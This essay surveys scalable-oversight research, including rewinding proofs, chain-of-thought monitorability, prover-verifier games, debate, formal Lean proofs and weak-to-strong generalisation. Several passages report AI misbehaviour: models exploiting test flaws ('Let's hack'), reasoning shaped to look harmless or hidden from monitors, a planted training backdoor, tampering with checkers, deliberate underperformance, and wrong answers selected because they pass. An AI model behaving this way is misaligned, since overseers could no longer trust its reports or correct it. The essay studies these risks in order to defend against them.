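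But the verifier was roughly as strong as the writer, which started each round from the verifier's weights. In the final tests, a single model wrote the proofs and examined them. Kirchner and colleagues had found that training against an equally strong verifier did little to make the prover explain its answers, and Shao and colleagues did not measure whether less capable readers could follow the proofs. Because the writer and verifier were so similar, they may also have missed the same flaws. If the verifier misses a flaw every time, the proof gets full marks and is then added to the verifier's own training data. The contest results are good evidence that this did not happen often, but no theorem rules it out.

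### Rewinding the model

Unlike someone questioning a human witness, a developer can save an AI model's state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different one, and the model will have no memory of the first. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) bases a method of proof on this. Like the method in Chen, Kalai and Xi's *How to Avoid Debate*, it needs only one prover, which may be dishonest.

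Suppose a model reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. The work includes thousands of small judgments that only a person could settle, such as whether a certain payment looks like a bribe. The check has three main steps:

1. The model commits to a full record of its work, including what it predicts a person would say about each small judgment. It keeps this record to itself.
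2. The verifier, an ordinary program, asks for one piece of the record at a time and restores the model to its earlier state before each request. The model can't adjust one answer to fit another, so it has to answer as if it had handed over the whole record.
3. The program checks that the pieces fit together and puts a small random sample of the judgments to a person.

The sample can be small because the guarantee covers only *robust* computations, whose result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the human judgments change. The result can therefore be false only if more than that fraction of the predictions of those judgments are wrong. If ε is 30%, checking one random prediction against a human judgment has at least a 30% chance of exposing a false result, and the chance that ten such checks all miss it is below 3%. The number of human judgments needed depends on ε, not on the length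 of the work.

For robust computations, Guan and colleagues proved that an honest model always convinces the verifier, while a dishonest model, even with unlimited computing power, fools it at most a third of the time. Repeating the check makes that chance as small as the developer wants. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the developer doesn't rewind. This restricts its use for AI agents, which often work with files and other programs.

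Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on the handwritten digits from the first debate experiment. The computation ran an image classifier on up to 67 million small samples of an image's pixels and took a majority vote of the results. The verifier needed about 80 of those results. The experiment confirms that the protocol runs as designed, but the researchers acknowledge that for a simple majority vote the verifier could have taken a random sample without a prover's help. They also chose images for which the vote was robust. It is unclear how many real tasks are robust in this way, just as it was unclear for debate how many have the stable arguments its theory needs.

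Rewinding doesn't require the model to write differently, so there is no reason to expect a legibility tax in the usual sense. It does require more computation. In the largest tests, the prover took about 60 times as long as carrying out the vote, although the ratio is exaggerated because the vote is so simple. The person also never receives an explanation. She answers a few small questions and has to trust the program that combines her answers.

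### Checks that a person can carry out

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the person more to do as the verifier, and the theory allows for her mistakes. In the main example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. She then picks requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails.

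Each passed check counts as evidence. If there are *J* requirements and she carries out a check correctly with probability *c*, a schedule with a conflict passes a check with a probability of at most

q = 1 − c/J

She starts with an evidence score of 1, divides it by *q* after every pass, and accepts the schedule once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of false acceptance she will tolerate. The theory guarantees that she will accept a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model answers. The guarantee for true claims is weaker, because with each extra check she or the model could make a mistake that causes a rejection.

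For a schedule with 100 requirements, a 90% chance of checking correctly and a 5% risk, she would need more than 300 passes. Reading through the whole list three times would take less effort. The method suits tasks in which a single check exposes a large share of errors. For example, to check the product of two large tables of numbers (matrices), she can use a short random test that catches a wrong product at least half the time. In a worked example, five such tests limit false acceptances to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% if she multiplies the tables herself and sometimes makes mistakes. These figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each job is, and a modest change in those assumptions makes direct multiplication good enough too.

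Nobody has tested the method with people. In the simulations run so far, one language model questioned another, without the random checks the method calls for. On difficult science questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of wrong answers from a stronger model told to defend them, and 9% when that model was also told that its judge was weaker. On a harder exam, with a model giving its own answers, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones without revision. Conversation alone doesn't make a weak judge reliable. The method's guarantee comes from checks with a known chance of exposing an error, and for most questions no one knows how to design such checks.

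### Readable answers and readable reasoning

Kirchner and colleagues' prover wrote a solution that was also its chain of thought, so rewarding clear solutions meant rewarding clear reasoning. Today's reasoning models usually write a long chain of thought and then a separate answer. Many researchers want developers to reward clear answers but be wary of rewarding clear reasoning, because the two are read for different purposes. A judge checks whether the answer is right, while a monitor, usually another AI model, checks the reasoning for signs that the model is doing something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs.

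*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning can be so informative. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). On hard problems, today's models need the written text as working memory, because they can do only a limited number of steps in a row without writing something down. They tend to write out their reasoning on easier problems too. And if training rewards only the final result, it doesn't directly reward reasoning that looks good, so a model may write down intentions that its answers would never reveal. For instance, models that exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

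If a developer rewards reasoning that looks sensible or harmless, the model may learn to produce it without behaving any better. The shop owner's AI had the same incentive when it learned to write programs that passed the tests on her few invoices. But a bad program will eventually fail and reveal the problem, whereas if the model has learned to make its reasoning look good, the developer loses one of their few warnings.

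Korbak and colleagues don't treat leaving a model's reasoning alone as an absolute rule. Rewarding good steps, as Lightman and colleagues' step marking could do, might teach models to reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. A developer might reasonably accept slightly less revealing reasoning for a much better-behaved model. Leaving the reasoning alone is also risky, because long training on results can make it drift from ordinary English. Nobody yet knows how much of either kind of training a model can undergo before its reasoning is no longer informative.

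It is also hard to train only the answer, because the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding good-looking answers may change the reasoning too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among the known threats, along with developers accidentally letting the reasoning affect the grade. Kim and Lee's arrangement should avoid the problem, though they did not test this, because their solver is a separate model that finishes training before they reward the translator for clarity.

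A translator could also help a monitor. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a model to turn another model's reasoning into text that a monitor can read. Kim and Lee reward their translator for making a good case for the solver's answer. A translator for a monitor would need a different reward, because the monitor needs the bad reasons as well as the good ones.

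All of this assumes that the reasoning is there to read, which is becoming less certain. OpenAI had found that models were surprisingly poor at controlling what appeared in their chains of thought, and considered this good news. By December 2026 the outlook was worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

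Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at controlling what their reasoning contains when instructed to, though AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

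This trend may have little to do with rewards for readable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues had warned that as models learn to do more complex reasoning without writing it down, fewer tasks will require them to write it out. A developer who never rewards a model for how its reasoning looks may still end up with less of it to read. A translator can't recover steps that the solver never wrote, but it could still write a sound proof that 168 books is the right total, and a reader could check that proof without knowing how the solver got there.

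## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

A reader can check that the library lent 168 books just by adding two numbers and rereading the question. Scalable oversight needs checks about this easy for work that is far harder to produce. Jan Leike has argued that such checks are common. John Wentworth replied that they seem common because the problems people think of are easy to check by definition.

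### Leike's argument

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, depends on evaluation being easier than production for "many tasks". By "easier" they meant that evaluation takes less labour, requires fewer insights, or has lower computational complexity.

Leike defended a broader version of this claim in his December 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Sports fans who could never play professionally can tell who is winning, and a sport that only experts could follow would have no audience. People compare smartphones they could not build. Employers judge their staff in far less time than the work takes, and Leike argues that if these judgments were worthless, companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest.

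He also gives figures from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). When separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, because committees reject most papers. If each accepted a quarter of them at random, they would still agree 62.5% of the time. With the same acceptance rate and 77% agreement, each would reject 46% of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees may also agree because they missed the same flaw. Still, the reviewers clearly did better than chance, in about 1% of the time it takes to write a paper.

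Leike also lists exceptions. Someone buying a food supplement would need a laboratory to find out what is in it, and the market is full of poor products. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. Two of his caveats matter more for AI. An answer designed to deceive may be much harder to check than an honest one, and a program may be much harder to check if it is too dangerous to run. Leike thinks rewriting such a program could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

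He wants an AI that speeds up alignment research, and he would throw away any of its work that people can't evaluate rigorously. His plan works even if some answers are hard to check, as long as enough of the useful research is left.

### A program that halts

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), Wentworth argues that the complexity class NP can't be evidence that solutions are usually easy to check, because it is defined to contain only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that *halts*, meaning that it eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, for instance one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

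Several commenters objected that this compares two different jobs, because the writer can choose one simple program while the checker has to handle every program. One said that if he asked for a program that halts and got one he couldn't understand, he would send it back. Another pointed out that in complexity theory, checking means checking a proof that comes with the answer, and Wentworth's writer supplies no proof. For example, it is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recognise the result as a product of two primes, unless the writer also supplies the primes.

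A checker can therefore make her job easier by restricting what she accepts. For example, many websites don't let users write raw HTML, the code that web pages are made of, because harmful HTML is hard to spot. Instead they offer a simpler format that makes it much easier to keep harmful code out.

The discussion then turned to checkers who face an adversary. One participant argued that reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. Another participant replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that people can delegate work to an AI as long as they have a meaningful chance of catching it when it cheats.

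Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different claims. One set of invoices can prove that the shop owner's program has a bug, but not that it has none. An AI reviewer can keep finding bugs for her to fix, and the program will improve. But when the reviewer stops finding bugs, she can't tell whether any remain. A commenter raised this worry about relying on AI to point out problems.

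The more optimistic participant asked for an example of a security flaw that people struggle to recognise even after someone points it out. He had looked at entries to a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once shown it. The sceptic answered that people would rarely notice such a flaw, so not having seen one proves little. With software, though, anyone who claims to have found a flaw can demonstrate it by attacking the program. Other subjects often have no such test, and with an obfuscated argument even the opposing debater can't say where the flaw is.

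### A proof too long to read

Mathematical proofs can be very hard for people to check, even though they ought to be the easiest case. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees worked on it for four years and then said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales decided to have a computer check every step. Putting the proof into a form it could check took until 2014, more than eleven years after he announced the project.

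On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. No person could read it all, and Alpöge said he had not mastered all the mathematics in it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. One of the checking programs took 28 minutes on a machine running 80 threads.

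Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof described as "verified in Lean". Diario TI's *Un matemático de Anthropic y Claude prueban la hipótesis de Riemann* describes checks that answer all four.

| Question | What people did |
|---|---|
| Is the statement the right one? | They confirmed that the proof used Mathlib's existing definition, which experts had reviewed |
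| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | They put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with the theorem |
| Does it exploit a fault in Lean? | They ran the exported proof through Lean's own checker and several others written in different languages |

A computer can't check whether a formal statement means what it was intended to mean, and a slightly wrong statement could lead to a flawless proof of something much easier. This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described a formal statement of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* in July 2025, more than a year before anyone had a proof. The statement fits on one line, although a reader also has to trust the definitions it uses.

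People also have to trust the checking program, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, does the checking, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. Two of the checkers used on this proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The mathematicians also ran the checks on an inert copy of the files, so that malicious code in the originals could not interfere. This precaution would matter for any AI-written answer that a computer checks, since tampering with the checker might be easier for a model than satisfying it.

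A dispute over another proof shows why the exact statement of a theorem matters. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problems. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind the forces that hold atomic nuclei together. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that the theorem OpenAI later released in Lean is weaker than the announcement suggested. The official problem description excludes this kind of existence proof unless the solver also establishes certain properties of the theory. Further proof checking can't settle the disagreement, because it is about what the theorem means.

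On 25 November, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions of the Riemann proof, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. They could rewrite the proof this drastically without much risk because the computer would reject any mistake they introduced, a protection that a translator rewriting ordinary solutions doesn't have. But even the 76,000-line version doesn't explain the ideas behind the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo who checked that version, has also been writing up the ideas in ordinary mathematical language, with help from several AI models. His 22 November draft had 265 pages and was still incomplete.

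### Proofs about software

Proofs can also settle whether a program works on every input, the kind of question that made the shop owner's job difficult. According to Hindustan Times, Microsoft developed Lean to check that software would work as intended, and people began using it for mathematics soon afterwards.

A proof about software covers only the property it proves. For example, a proof that a program can't crash on any input of up to 100 bytes doesn't cover longer inputs or runs that finish but give the wrong result. It still covers far more than testing could, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible 100-byte inputs.

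A similar proof could show the shop owner that her program will never crash, but the program might still book refunds in the wrong tax year. To rule that out, someone would have to write the tax rules in a formal language, which can take as much work as writing the program. The owner would then have to check that the formal rules are right. That is still much easier for her than reading twenty thousand lines of code, as long as the rules are much shorter than the program and she can understand them.

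Leike cites *Rice's theorem* as a reason to expect hidden flaws in programs to be hard to find. The theorem extends the result about halting by showing that, for almost any question about what a program does, no algorithm can answer correctly for all programs. But it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, especially if the programmer can rewrite the parts that make the proof hard.

### When the answer key is wrong

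Many questions have a definite answer but no proof that a computer can check, so experimenters compare the model's answer with a person's solution. This comparison is quick only because someone has already solved the problem.

The person who wrote the answer key may have made mistakes, which matter more as models improve. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of questions and the key is wrong on a different 4%. They will disagree on 6%, and the model will be right in two-thirds of those cases. Someone who trusts the key will report the model's accuracy as 94% when it is really 98%.

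When an answer key is wrong, a model trained on it loses reward for answering correctly. Prover–verifier games have the same weakness. The verifier learns from the wrong key to reject a correct solution, and the helpful prover gets more reward for arguing convincingly for the wrong answer.

If a model's solution shows an error in the answer key, someone can correct the key. But people have a reason to look again only when the model and the key disagree. If both contain the same mistake, the answer gets full marks and nobody investigates. This could easily happen, since models learn from what people have written.

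### Does the checker have to be stronger?

Lean's kernel can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis although it could never have found one. Checking an ordinary written answer usually takes some knowledge of the subject, so one might expect the checker to need at least as much as the model that wrote it. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested this with small language models. One model answers a question. A second reads the answer without writing anything, and the researchers record how much probability it would have given to each *token*, or piece of text, in the answer. If the answer has *T* tokens and the second model gives token *t* a probability of *p*ₜ, then

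surprise = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ)

An answer scores 2 if every token had a probability of one-half, and 100 if every token had a probability of 1%. In one example, the first model was asked when the United States entered the Second World War and confidently answered 1942. The second model gave "1942" a low probability, a sign that something was wrong (the correct year is 1941).

The researchers measured how well this works by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal would give 50%. On the MMLU exam questions, the second model's surprise averaged 73%, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. The size of the second model's advantage in answering these questions made no clear difference, but a stronger second model did help on open-ended trivia questions.

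A model that can solve a problem won't necessarily detect another model's mistake, at least by this measure. On school mathematics, one checker could solve 90% of the problems and the model it checked only 37%, but the score was just 65%. Gorbett and Jana think the signal on knowledge questions comes mainly from differences between the models. A checker from another model family is less likely to share the first model's mistakes, even if it makes just as many of its own.

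The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and nobody had trained the first one to avoid surprising the second. A model trained that way could learn to give whatever answer the checker expected. Kirchner and colleagues had a related problem when their verifier was as large as the prover, perhaps because the prover could easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These results suggest that a checker doesn't always have to be stronger than the model it checks, but it does need some other advantage, such as an answer written in a form it can test or a tendency to make different mistakes.

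### Answers selected because they pass

A check that works well on ordinary mistakes can fail once a model has many chances to get past it. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong answers. A model that can't solve a problem writes 20 different wrong answers and submits one that the checker accepts. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrong answer gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

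Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of selection to a huge number of attempts and changes the model so that it writes more of whatever passed. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong programs after the model writing them was trained, although the problems and the time limit stayed the same. Kenton and colleagues later saw the same effect with a model as the judge. How hard an answer is to check therefore depends on the training of the model that wrote it as well as on the task.

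Leike expected models to learn to fool their human evaluators at some point. In one of his examples, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a secret signal sets off. Most reviewers would not think of this trick, so if a malicious AI wrote the training code, they could read every line and still approve it.

Formal proofs are much better protected against repeated attempts. If a checker accepts a wrong answer once in a billion tries, 20 attempts raise the risk to only 20 in a billion. It therefore hardly matters how many failed proofs a model writes before Lean accepts one, whereas extra drafts greatly increase the risk that a tired person will accept a wrong answer.

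### Research without an answer key

Research is the work Leike most wanted AI to take over, and it may be the hardest to check. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he concedes that academic research is notoriously hard to evaluate. Government funding agencies have few ways to tell good research from bad, non-experts typically make the decisions, and a lot of the money goes to low-quality work. Citation counts, one common measure, reward researchers for chasing citations. Leike accepts that an AI could learn to produce alignment research that scores well on any such measure and looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed. He still thinks some measures could be useful for a while before that happens.

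Some parts of research are easier to judge than others, as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues for alignment research. Anyone with enough computing power can measure whether a new training method works better than the old one. It is harder to say whether an experiment tested the right thing, or whether a safety method that works on today's models will work on more capable ones.

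Leike argues that even alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. Otherwise, a person who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. So anyone who thinks human researchers can make progress must think they can recognise good work. But people judge research partly by who wrote it and whether that person's earlier work held up, and they usually assume the author believes what the paper says. They have less reason to assume this about a model trained to win approval.

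Evan Hubinger has compared scalable oversight with how science discovers new truths. Scientists test ideas against the world, which corresponds to rewarding a model for results. They also use peer review, which corresponds to training against a judge, and he puts debate in this category. Scientists also make progress because they care about a problem, work on it for years and share what they find, including their failures. Markets can also pay people for good ideas before the results are in, because investors can bet on them.

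Hubinger is sceptical of peer review. Whole disciplines have learned to satisfy reviewers by *p-hacking*, or trying different analyses until one gives a publishable result. He thinks most good science comes from people honestly trying to solve a problem. If he is right, Leike's figures from NeurIPS are weaker evidence than they look, because twelve hours of reviewing may be enough for a paper by mostly honest authors but far too little for one by an author trained to get papers accepted.

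He is more hopeful about markets and thinks researchers have neglected them. A developer could train one model to forecast the results of experiments, then reward another for ideas that change the forecasts. Keeping the forecasts accurate would still require real results, which some questions may never produce. Someone who read Hubinger's proposal asked how it would work for philosophy, which has no experiments to run or bets to settle. If peer review can't be trusted either, the only option left is to rely on the model's good faith, and nobody yet has a model whose good faith and competence in philosophy they can trust.

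## Did the field shift from stronger judges to checkable answers, and why?

Most of the methods described so far aim to get a sound verdict from a judge who is weaker than the model. They differ in what training changes, what the judge reads and whether anyone must already know the right answers. The table also includes weak-to-strong generalisation, a rival approach in which a weaker supervisor labels examples for a stronger model to learn from but doesn't check that model's work.

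| Method | What training changes | What the judge sees | Who must know the right answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification (2018) | The model, which learns to imitate a person helped by its copies | The copies' replies to smaller questions | Nobody |
| Debate (2018) | The debaters, which learn to win | A short exchange about the disputed part of an argument | Nobody |
| Critiques (2022) | The critic | An answer and its alleged flaws | Nobody in principle, though CriticGPT trained partly on planted bugs |
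| Step marking (2023) | A model that learns to mark steps | Every step of a solution | The people marking the steps knew the final answers |
| Prover–verifier game (2024) | The prover and the judge | One finished solution | The experimenters |
| Decoupled prover–verifier game (2026) | A solver, a translator and the judge | A rewritten solution | The experimenters |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation (2023) | The strong model | Only the problem, which it labels itself | Nobody |

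Experimenters need known answers to score any of these methods, but the last column is about whether training requires them. Amplification and debate were meant to work on questions with no answer key, so a researcher who moves from debate to the prover–verifier game takes on the new requirement of having one for training.

### OpenAI's projects

The evidence for a shift comes mostly from one company. OpenAI's researchers worked on amplification and debate in 2018, then supervised book summaries one level at a time in 2021. They trained models to write critiques in 2022, collected ratings of individual solution steps in 2023, and trained a model to write for a weaker reader in 2024. Over those six years, the human's job shrank from assembling an answer out of parts to deciding whether to accept a finished one.

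The 2024 project came from the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Kirchner and colleagues credit it to the team's "Games" group. The team aimed "to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* in Transformer, an online magazine about AI. Leike and Sutskever argued that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so methods that depend on human supervision will stop working.

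That aim gives no reason to prefer checkable answers to better judges, and the team worked on both. OpenAI published its papers on CriticGPT, which helps the judge, and on the prover–verifier game within weeks of each other, and Nat McAleese co-wrote both. Kirchner, Yining Chen and Leike had also co-written the team's December 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalisation. The group seems to have been trying several ideas at once, so the evidence for a shift is weaker than the dates alone suggest.

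### What the older methods had in common with the game

Amplification and debate also relied on claims that a judge could check. The judge could settle the debate about prime numbers by checking whether 9 is prime, and in amplification the person handles only small questions.

Kirchner and colleagues also don't present their game as a break with this work. They cite the 2018 papers on amplification and reward modelling when explaining why they use a weak verifier. They describe their set-up as similar to a debate in which both sides make a single statement simultaneously, except that the judge doesn't see the two statements together. The main difference is who makes the argument simple enough to check. In a debate, the opponent narrows a long argument down to one small claim, whereas in the game the prover has to write a solution that the judge can follow without an opponent's help.

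Research on debate also continued. Google DeepMind calls its research on helping people supervise AI with AI assistance "amplified oversight", and in 2026 its researchers trained a model against a critic to stop the model from exploiting a weaker judge. Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, posted the alignment team's research agenda on a forum on 7 May 2025. The next day he posted a sketch of a *safety case* based on debate. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) Two more posts about debate followed in June.

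Irving has since co-founded Resolution, a non-profit research organisation that includes much of the institute's alignment team. Its founding post still lists amplification and debate among the areas it hopes to work on. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution raised $160 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving and had almost 30 staff within a couple of months.

The *Scalable Oversight* topic page on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, gives a rough idea of what its users associate with the term. The page's definition, last edited in April 2026, mentions weaker AIs supervising a stronger one and AIs debating each other, but not prover–verifier games. Of about fifty posts listed up to October 2026, six have "debate" in the title and none mentions a prover–verifier game. Forum users choose what to list, so the page may miss work that appears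 only in academic papers, such as Hammond and Adam-Day's neural interactive proofs and Kim and Lee's decoupled game, which both build on the 2021 and 2024 games.

Research on stronger judges has expanded too. *Oversight Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training "oversight assistants" that study another AI and report to people in terms they can act on. A person could ask such an assistant when a model deliberately underperforms, or whether it has an objective it wouldn't admit to. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes how the research organisation Transluce is training agents to search for situations in which a model fails. These assistants help the judge, as the copies in amplification did, but they investigate how a model behaves across many situations instead of helping to assess one answer.

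So the field as a whole did not shift. But one team, which could have concentrated on debate or critics, also tried to change how the model writes, and that choice needs explaining.

### Reasons for changing how the model writes

One reason, according to Kirchner and colleagues, is that training a model only to reach correct answers can make its solutions harder to follow. They designed their method to limit this effect. They use a short sorting program to illustrate the danger that a very capable but poorly aligned AI might write efficient code that nobody can read. They compare what they want from a model to a court's written opinion, which gives the reasons for a decision so that others can examine them.

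This is the best-supported explanation because it comes from the researchers. It is also a reason not to rely on better judges alone, since the model's writing could become less readable as fast as the judges improve. But the decline in readability was one of the experiment's results, so it may not have prompted the project.

The mixed results of debate experiments probably had some influence. Kirchner and colleagues cite Parrish and colleagues' finding that debate did not help people with little time, but they also knew of Khan and colleagues' successful debates. They wanted a "less artificial" task than the fictional stories used in most later debate experiments. This explains why they chose mathematics but not why they didn't use debate, since they could have run debates about mathematics. The clearest evidence that debate adds little when the judge can see the whole problem came from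 Kenton, Siegel and colleagues in July 2024. That evidence is unlikely to have prompted the prover–verifier project, whose paper appeared the same month.

The theoretical difficulties with debate may explain the shift, but this is an inference from the dates and a resemblance between the two pieces of work. Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that a debate lets a judge trust only about as much as a single written proof does, and the 2024 game asks for a single written solution. Kirchner and colleagues don't mention obfuscated arguments in their review of earlier oversight work. Irving, who takes obfuscated arguments seriously, responded by designing new forms of debate.

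In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He also said that people can argue for hours and make dozens or hundreds of points, but models become less accurate after a few turns of arguing back and forth. A developer working with such models might reasonably prefer a single finished solution, but Irving thinks experiments with today's models can't show how debate would work with the models he is worried about, because a superintelligent model wouldn't have this weakness.

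### Research that people would have to check

Leike, who now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, still hopes to automate alignment research. According to Transformer, he considers this "much easier" than aligning an AI smarter than people. The goal would be a model that is as good at alignment research as the researchers are and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

People could check such a model's work more easily if it wrote clearly, so the plan is a plausible reason to train models to write checkable answers, but it is an equally good reason to improve the judges. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate doesn't rise as AI improves. He proposes using AI to help people evaluate, which was also the purpose of amplification in 2018.

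A model could also learn to write research that only looks careful. Transformer compares models training their successors to the children's game of telephone. The instruction "check your work carefully" might gradually turn into "make your work look carefully checked", which would make errors harder for a person to notice rather than making the answers more reliable.

Resolution, Irving's new organisation, wants automated researchers to produce theory as well as experiments, partly because theory gives people another way to reject false progress. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". But their proofs will be about simplified models of AI training, and even a correct proof can't show that its assumptions hold for a real model, so they also want to test the conclusions. They warn that some research depends on judgment people learn through long experience, and that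 an AI's mistakes there may be very hard to catch. Resolution is therefore relying on checkable outputs for some of its research while continuing to develop debate.

### Where the researchers went

Researchers' moves between institutions partly explain where the work was done. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and now leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. Irving moved from OpenAI to Google DeepMind, then to the AI Security Institute and Resolution. His colleagues produced much of the new debate theory, including doubly-efficient debate at DeepMind in 2023 and prover–estimator debate at the AI Security Institute in 2025.

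OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, two months before the prover–verifier paper came out. Kirchner and colleagues note that Leike, Harri Edwards and Yuri Burda did the work while at OpenAI, which implies that they had left, but include no such note for Kirchner. The team's break-up may explain why the prover–verifier game did not become a larger programme at OpenAI, and Irving's moves may explain why debate research flourished elsewhere.

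This is an inference from dates and job titles, not an explanation the researchers have given. If it is right, the order in which papers appeared is poor evidence of which method works better, because work on a method can slow when a few people change jobs.

### Trusting the model to learn the right lesson

An early disagreement about oversight was whether models would keep behaving well as they were scaled up. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. By Irving's account, Amodei expected that models would if they were trained on enough good behaviour. Irving expected something to change once models surpassed human ability, because none of the training data would come from that situation.

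Irving's example comes from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind. The researchers had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they then trained it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems. The interviewer suggested that a more capable model would not make this mistake. Irving agreed that better models might generalise better, but thought developers were relying on this too much.

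*Weak-to-strong generalisation* is a way to study how far a strong model can go beyond what its supervisor knows. Burns and colleagues introduced the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A weak model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Researchers then measure how much of the gap between the two it closes:

performance gap recovered = (A − W) / (S − W)

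W is the weak teacher's accuracy, A is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and S is the strong model's accuracy if trained on correct labels instead. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. If it reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a score of 0.75. If it reaches only 60%, the score is 0.

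The strong model can do better than its teacher because it may already know how to do the task, so the labels only have to show it which of its abilities to use. If the teacher's mistakes are random, the correct rule may still fit the labels better than any other simple rule. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, the model can learn the pattern too. For example, if a shop owner approves every bookkeeping program that passes her few test invoices, an AI trained on her verdicts could learn to write programs that pass those invoices rather than programs that work, because that rule fits her verdicts better.

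Burns and colleagues had a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervise GPT-4. When trained with a method that encouraged it to rely on its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was far better than its supervisor but short of what GPT-4 could do. The approach is appealing for oversight because the supervisor never has to understand the strong model's answers, but the supervisor also can't tell from those answers whether the model learned the intended rule.

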